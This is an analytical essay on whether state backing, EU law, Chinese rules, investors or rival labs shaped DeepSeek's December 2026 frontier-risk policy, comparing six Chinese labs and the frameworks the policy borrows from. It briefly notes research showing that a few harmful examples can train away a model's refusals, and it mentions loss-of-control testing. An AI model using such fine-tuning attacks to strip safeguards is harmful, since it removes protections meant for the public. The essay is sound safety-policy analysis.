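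DeepSeek made its known safety commitments, such as the Chinese industry pledge of December 2024, as a company. No DeepSeek researcher is known to have signed an international statement on catastrophic risk in a personal capacity. Travel advice cannot fully explain this, since people can sign a statement without leaving Hangzhou.

### What silence can mean

If DeepSeek's researchers say nothing in public, outsiders cannot tell whether they are afraid to speak. Some may be, while others may never have thought much about pathogens, or may have raised a concern with Liang and been satisfied with his answer.

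Former employees are the most promising source of evidence. Someone now at Xiaomi or ByteDance could describe what happened when a colleague questioned a release, although they might still fear the authorities or a lawsuit. If several people independently said that managers had punished warnings, that would suggest suppression, but if they couldn't remember anyone raising a concern, indifference would be more likely. An account of Liang delaying a release because of a test result would be the best evidence that private objection works.

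If DeepSeek's engineers could present papers on model architecture abroad but those invited to safety meetings could not go, officials or managers would appear to be restricting discussion of safety, not just protecting trade secrets. Refusing both groups equally would suggest a general fear of leaks. Nobody has published a comparison of how the two groups' travel requests are handled.

DeepSeek could provide evidence of whether staff can object, without exposing any individual, by publishing how many releases the ethics committee had considered, how many it had delayed or refused, and how often a member had dissented. A long run of unanimous approvals would be ambiguous, since it could result from either careful preparation or timid members. A single recorded dissent, followed by an extra test and no harm to the dissenter's career, would be much more informative.

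## Whether state backing caused the changes

State backing explains the travel limits on DeepSeek's staff better than it explains the company's new openness about risk. Government agencies reportedly decide which of its specialists may go abroad. But the December 2026 policy borrows heavily from a European code of practice and from the work of Concordia AI, and DeepSeek published it when other Chinese labs were taking similar steps.

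The order of events proves little, because almost 22 months passed between Liang's meeting with Xi and the policy. In that time DeepSeek built stronger models, took outside money and came under new foreign and Chinese rules, and its rivals published safety plans. Any of these could have led to the policy. Comparing DeepSeek with other Chinese labs and tracing the source of the policy's wording help to separate these possible causes.

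### Six labs with different ties to the state

If the leaders' favour made the difference, DeepSeek should have changed sooner, or more, than labs that received less of it.

| Lab | Ties to the state | Risk framework | Dangerous-capability results | Outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Research institute backed by the city government | July 2025, revised July 2026 | July 2025 and February 2026 | None known |
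| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Tsinghua University spin-off with money from city governments | November 2026 | None known | Security partners, before it released GLM-5.3's weights in 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Meetings with leaders in 2025, state investors in 2026 | December 2026 | November 2026, from Concordia AI | November 2026, after release |
| Alibaba | Private company, represented at Xi's 2025 meeting | None known | None known | None known |
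| MiniMax | Listed company whose head met the premier in January 2026 | None known | None known | None known |
| Moonshot | Private company | None known | None known | Only as a comparison in tests of other models |

Shanghai AI Laboratory is the closest of the six to the state, and it disclosed the most and the earliest. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, published in July 2025, covers a range of leading models in seven risk areas. It reports that no model reached an unacceptable level of risk, although most were persuasive enough to reach the warning level for manipulation. The paper's 2026 update added 17 harder hacking scenarios. Close ties to the state therefore do not always stop a lab from disclosing risks. But safety research is part of this laboratory's job, and it has no popular chatbot to protect, so a company might behave differently.

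Z.ai is a fairer comparison because it sells access to its models and also releases weights. It handled GLM-5.3 more cautiously than DeepSeek handled V4. Citing the risk of misuse, it first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then opened access more widely, and published the weights last. In November it issued its own risk management rules with Concordia AI (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*). Although Z.ai had signed the Seoul commitments and DeepSeek had not, DeepSeek issued its rules only weeks later.

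The founders of Alibaba and Tencent were also at Xi's meeting. Both companies recently said they would reduce their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, to make releasing the weights safer, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源*, from the Chinese news site Guancha (2026).

Neither MiniMax nor Moonshot is known to have published a similar risk policy, although MiniMax's head attended the premier's symposium in January 2026. Meeting the premier is evidently not enough to make a company publish one.

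Six labs are too few to estimate how much difference state favour makes on average. They also differ in size, ownership and products. China's leaders tend to invite companies that have already succeeded, so the favoured labs are often the ones with the most capable models and the most reason to test them. A few cases can still disprove a general rule, as Shanghai AI Laboratory and MiniMax do.

All six labs also face some state pressure. The reported travel approvals cover Alibaba staff, MiniMax had to register its models under the export rules, and the internet regulator reportedly questioned staff at both Moonshot and DeepSeek. Pressure on every lab cannot explain why one differs from the rest, but it could have moved them all in the same direction. A comparison within China would miss that shared effect and can only test whether DeepSeek's special standing added anything. There is little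 sign that it did.

### What DeepSeek took from Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory

DeepSeek based its red lines on the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0, which Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory published in July 2026. The framework is voluntary and is intended as a model for any developer. Its six stages are identifying risks, setting thresholds, analysing the model, evaluating the result, reducing the risk and governing the whole process.

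The framework sets yellow lines, which serve as early warnings, as well as red ones. A model below the yellow line is in a green zone, where the developer may release it with ordinary care. A model in the yellow zone needs extra safeguards and authorisation. In the red zone, the developer should restrict or stop the model's deployment, and perhaps its development. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes one biological red line in the 2025 version, which concerned making harmful agents easier to acquire and spread. Developers would check for this partly with standard tests of biological knowledge and laboratory skills.

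Three things together determine how close a model is to a red line. In the case of a pathogen, they would work roughly as follows:

- The deployment environment is where the model runs, for instance behind DeepSeek's filters or on a private computer.
- The threat source is whoever or whatever could cause the harm, such as a lone beginner or a well-funded group.
- The enabling capability is the skill that the harm depends on, such as working out why a culture keeps dying.

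According to Guancha, DeepSeek adopted these three dimensions along with red lines in five categories. It sorts models into tiers by comparing them with rivals, and did not adopt the coloured zones, at least not by name.

DeepSeek's policy is even closer to the framework that Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai. Both documents list the same five benefits of open weights in the same order, from academic research to defences that users can customise, which reduce dependence on "any single point of failure". DeepSeek's version, which Zhidx gives in Chinese, reads almost like a translation of the English one. Tse and colleagues also advise developers to ask which release channel suits a model instead of whether to release it, and ChinaTechNews reported that DeepSeek framed its decision in the same way.

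The overlap is too extensive to be a plausible coincidence. Either one group worked from the other's text or both had the same adviser. Concordia AI is the obvious link, since it co-wrote both frameworks and was assessing V4 Pro for DeepSeek at about that time. That doesn't prove Concordia drafted the policy, but DeepSeek clearly did not develop its approach alone, and these passages can be explained without an official having dictated it.

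DeepSeek did more than copy Tse and colleagues, though. It tests for loss of control, which they left off their list of risks because they found no substantial evidence that releasing weights makes it worse. DeepSeek is also stricter about models that only equal the best closed ones. It has to show a safety margin before releasing the weights of such a model, while Tse and colleagues reserve the most intensive checks for models that surpass the best closed ones.

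Judging by press accounts, DeepSeek's most important omission is a test in which the developer tries to train a model's refusals away. Tse and colleagues consider this test necessary before releasing weights, and cite research in which a small number of harmful examples was enough to undo safety training. If DeepSeek knew the advice, it may have left the test out because running it takes skilled people and scarce chips.

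The state contributed to these changes indirectly. It supports Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose staff helped write the red lines that DeepSeek adopted. But any lab can use those red lines, including one without state backing.

### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. Providers of the most capable models must evaluate them, test them against attacks, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply.

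These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines on 2 August 2026, and a fine can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Models on the European market before August 2025, such as R1, have until August 2027 to comply, but V4 had no such grace period. DeepSeek released V4 Pro 0813 eleven days after enforcement began, and the outside assessment and the policy both followed within four months. The timing fits European law much better than it fits a meeting in February 2025.

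If DeepSeek was responding to the Act, its documents should resemble the European ones. Its use of the term "systemic risk" is only weak evidence of this. DeepSeek wrote that these dangers are commonly called either systemic or frontier risks, as National Business Daily reported, and many Chinese writers use both terms. The four risk areas are better evidence. The European code singles out cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. DeepSeek lists the same areas but leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons. However, the red lines from Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory cover almost the same risks, so DeepSeek could have taken its list from these Chinese organisations instead.

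Whoever drafted DeepSeek's policy had very probably read the European code and the Act. According to Zhidx, DeepSeek promises to protect its models and infrastructure against systemic risks from unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft of the model's parameters. The code's security commitment covers the same three dangers in the same order. Protection against theft is an unexpected promise from a company that usually publishes its parameters, though it makes sense for a model that DeepSeek has not released. The required contents of DeepSeek's model cards also closely follow the Act's list, including the release date, distribution, architecture, number of parameters and licence.

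DeepSeek's choice of evaluator might be another sign. The European AI Office, which enforces the rules on these models, selected Concordia AI as one of 20 organisations for a 2026 workshop on the qualifications and independence it should require of outside evaluators. Concordia AI's assessment could therefore be useful to DeepSeek in dealing with European regulators. But Concordia AI is also a natural choice for any Chinese company that wants a systemic risk assessment. And the European code generally expects outside evaluation before a release, while DeepSeek's came about 15 weeks after.

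There are also reasons to doubt that fear of European fines drove the policy. The list of the code's signatories as of December 2025 in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but no Chinese lab. It is also unclear whether DeepSeek's models fall under the heavier duties. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common estimate multiplies six operations by the number of parameters active at a time and by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. For V3 that gives:

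6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

V3 was therefore at about a third of the threshold, and R1, which required little extra training, was not much higher. A later model trained with three times as much computation would cross it, and the Commission can also designate a smaller model that is just as capable. Providers of open models below the threshold are exempt from much of the paperwork.

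Some of the policy's wording therefore came from European law, but it is less certain that the law motivated the policy, since a drafter can borrow useful wording without fearing the regulator. It would be stronger evidence of a legal motive if DeepSeek notified the Commission that a model had crossed the threshold, or appointed a representative in the European Union to deal with the AI Office.

### Chinese rules

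Chinese law is the most likely reason DeepSeek has an ethics committee. National measures on ethics review, in force since December 2023, require organisations to set up a science and technology ethics committee if they do AI research in ethically sensitive areas. The committee must have at least seven members, with a chair and vice-chairs. DeepSeek's committee matches that description and uses the official Chinese term in its name.

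Zhidx reported that DeepSeek first disclosed in December 2026 that it had already set up the committee, without saying when. The committee may be much older than the policy, in which case DeepSeek's staff have had a formal body to approach for longer than outsiders realised.

The legal requirement does not explain everything the committee does. The measures were written for reviewing research projects and do not require a vote on publishing a model's weights, which DeepSeek added. DeepSeek also seems to have departed from the measures' requirement that some members come from outside the organisation, since it draws members from its own teams and invites outsiders when necessary. The measures predate R1 and apply to companies whether or not the state favours them, so they are evidence that the state influences labs through ordinary regulation, not that DeepSeek's standing changed its behaviour.

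Lin (2025), in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, reported that officials drafted the government's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 with research organisations and leading companies and released it on 15 September 2025. It is separate from the similarly named framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory. A month after the release, Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, pointed to growing official concern about the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control.

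According to Tse and colleagues, the national framework recommends that open-model developers and open-source communities agree on shared rules, tell users about the risks and responsibilities that come with a download, and specify prohibited uses. DeepSeek's new model cards and licence terms would do the last two. The framework is a plausible influence, although European rules and ordinary good practice also encourage these steps. A third version of the framework appeared on 14 September 2026, less than three months before DeepSeek's policy, so Chinese guidance fits the timing about as well as European enforcement does.

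State backing explains the earlier disclosures less well. R1's safety report came out in Nature two days after version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, but the paper had already been through months of peer review, and the referees' requests are enough to explain the added detail. A Chinese rule more probably prompted DeepSeek's explanation of its training methods, which was vaguer than the safety report. DeepSeek published it on 1 September 2025, the day China's rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect.

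### Stronger models, new investors and rival labs

If stronger models were the cause, labs should have become more careful as their models became more dangerous, and there is some evidence that they did. In July 2025, none of the models that Shanghai AI Laboratory tested reached even the warning level for cyberattacks. By November 2026, Concordia AI named cyberattacks as one of its two main misuse concerns about V4 Pro. The tests were different, so the two results show progress only roughly. Z.ai, Alibaba and Tencent also became more cautious during the same period, for similar reasons.

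V4 Pro would probably fall into DeepSeek's lowest tier. DeepSeek may have written the stricter tiers for a stronger model that it expects to finish soon. This explanation would gain support if its next major model falls into one of them. If its models stay in the lowest tier for another year, it becomes more likely that DeepSeek wrote the stricter tiers to reassure someone.

DeepSeek may have wanted to reassure investors, among others. Sarah Sun, who runs the AI Governance Exchange, a non-profit in Singapore, contrasted Chinese discretion about risk with American labs' practice of publishing risk assessments partly to help raise money. Digitimes reported her comparison in 2025, when DeepSeek had no outside investors. A year later DeepSeek had dozens, and it published the assessment and the policy within weeks of its second funding round.

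Investors cannot fully explain the changes, though the timing suggests a connection. MiniMax has public shareholders but no known risk policy, and the private investors in DeepSeek's first round gave up their votes, so they could not have used them to demand one. A stock market listing would provide better evidence, because DeepSeek would have to describe its business risks to buyers of its shares and might cite the policy. It would also look bad if DeepSeek withheld the weights of a profitable model whose tests showed little danger.

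Rival labs more plausibly influenced DeepSeek over several years than over several days. Liu and other reporters presented DeepSeek's policy alongside OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety announcements of 18 and 30 November. But Concordia AI had published its assessment of V4 Pro on 25 November. DeepSeek must have commissioned that assessment well before OpenAI's announcement, so DeepSeek was already working on systemic risk. The announcements could at most have affected when DeepSeek published the policy.

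Foreign companies have been publishing frameworks for severe risks since 2023, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. DeepSeek therefore had examples to follow for about three years before it wrote its own policy. Z.ai may have influenced DeepSeek more, because it is a domestic competitor that also releases weights. After Z.ai's GLM-5.3, DeepSeek could no longer say that extra checks were incompatible with open release. Z.ai's rules also came out just before DeepSeek's.

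No single explanation accounts for all the changes. The most plausible account is that stronger models gave Chinese labs a reason to act, European law and coming scrutiny from investors made safety documents useful, and Concordia AI supplied much of the content. In this account, state regulation played a part, but it is hard to see one for state backing.

### Whether the limit on weights also serves export control

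A less flattering explanation for the policy is that DeepSeek may be preparing to keep its best models from foreigners because Beijing wants it to, and describing this as a safety measure because that sounds better abroad.

The timing and design of DeepSeek's policy give some support to the view that state backing caused the changes. The ministries proposed their export controls on 16 October 2026, and DeepSeek published its policy seven weeks later. One of the proposed thresholds covers models whose abilities rank in the world's top ten, and DeepSeek's strictest tier similarly applies to models at the frontier. Both the proposed controls and the policy treat hosted access more leniently than the release of weights, which is consistent with wanting foreigners to use Chinese AI without possessing it.

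However, the similarity has an innocent explanation. Anyone worried about misuse would treat the two channels differently, because filters protect only one of them. Z.ai gave outsiders controlled access to GLM-5.3 before publishing its weights, and announced this two months before the export proposal. American companies with no reason to help Beijing also keep their best weights private. The ministries promised automatic licences for open releases, and state-linked media had announced DeepSeek's registration in October, which suggests that officials did not want DeepSeek to stop publishing weights.

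Both motives could be present. An engineer may worry about hacking while a colleague on the policy team worries about the Commerce Ministry, and the same rule would satisfy them both. Telling the motives apart would require a model that one motive would lead DeepSeek to release and the other would lead it to withhold.

| Case | If safety decides | If export control decides |
|---|---|---|
| A model in the world's top ten overall, but weak in all four risk areas | DeepSeek releases the weights | DeepSeek withholds them |
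| A small model with a modest overall ranking, but the best in the world at finding pathogens' weak points or hacking networks | DeepSeek withholds the weights | DeepSeek releases them |
| A withheld frontier model that Chinese companies want to run themselves | DeepSeek refuses, or demands strict safeguards | DeepSeek supplies the weights inside China |

The case of the Chinese customers is probably the most useful. The other two will be rare, because a model that ranks highly overall usually programs well, and a model that programs well is usually good at hacking. But DeepSeek's new shareholders include China Mobile and China Telecom, which sell cloud computing and might well ask for the weights of a model that the public cannot download. Export rules apply only to transfers abroad, whereas a stolen or misused model is as dangerous in China as elsewhere. If DeepSeek supplied such weights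 freely in China but refused them abroad, its safety argument would be hard to believe.

By 4 December, one day after publishing the policy, DeepSeek had removed it from its transparency page, according to Guancha, which described its contents from copies other people had saved. DeepSeek is not known to have explained the removal. It may have found an error or wanted to calm developers who feared the end of its open releases. An official may also have objected, either to the limits themselves or to a Chinese company saying publicly that its models could help with weapons. If DeepSeek reposts the policy, a corrected date or a clearer sentence about open weights would suggest an ordinary revision. Official pressure to keep quiet would be more likely if the rules stayed the same but the promise to publish test results was gone.
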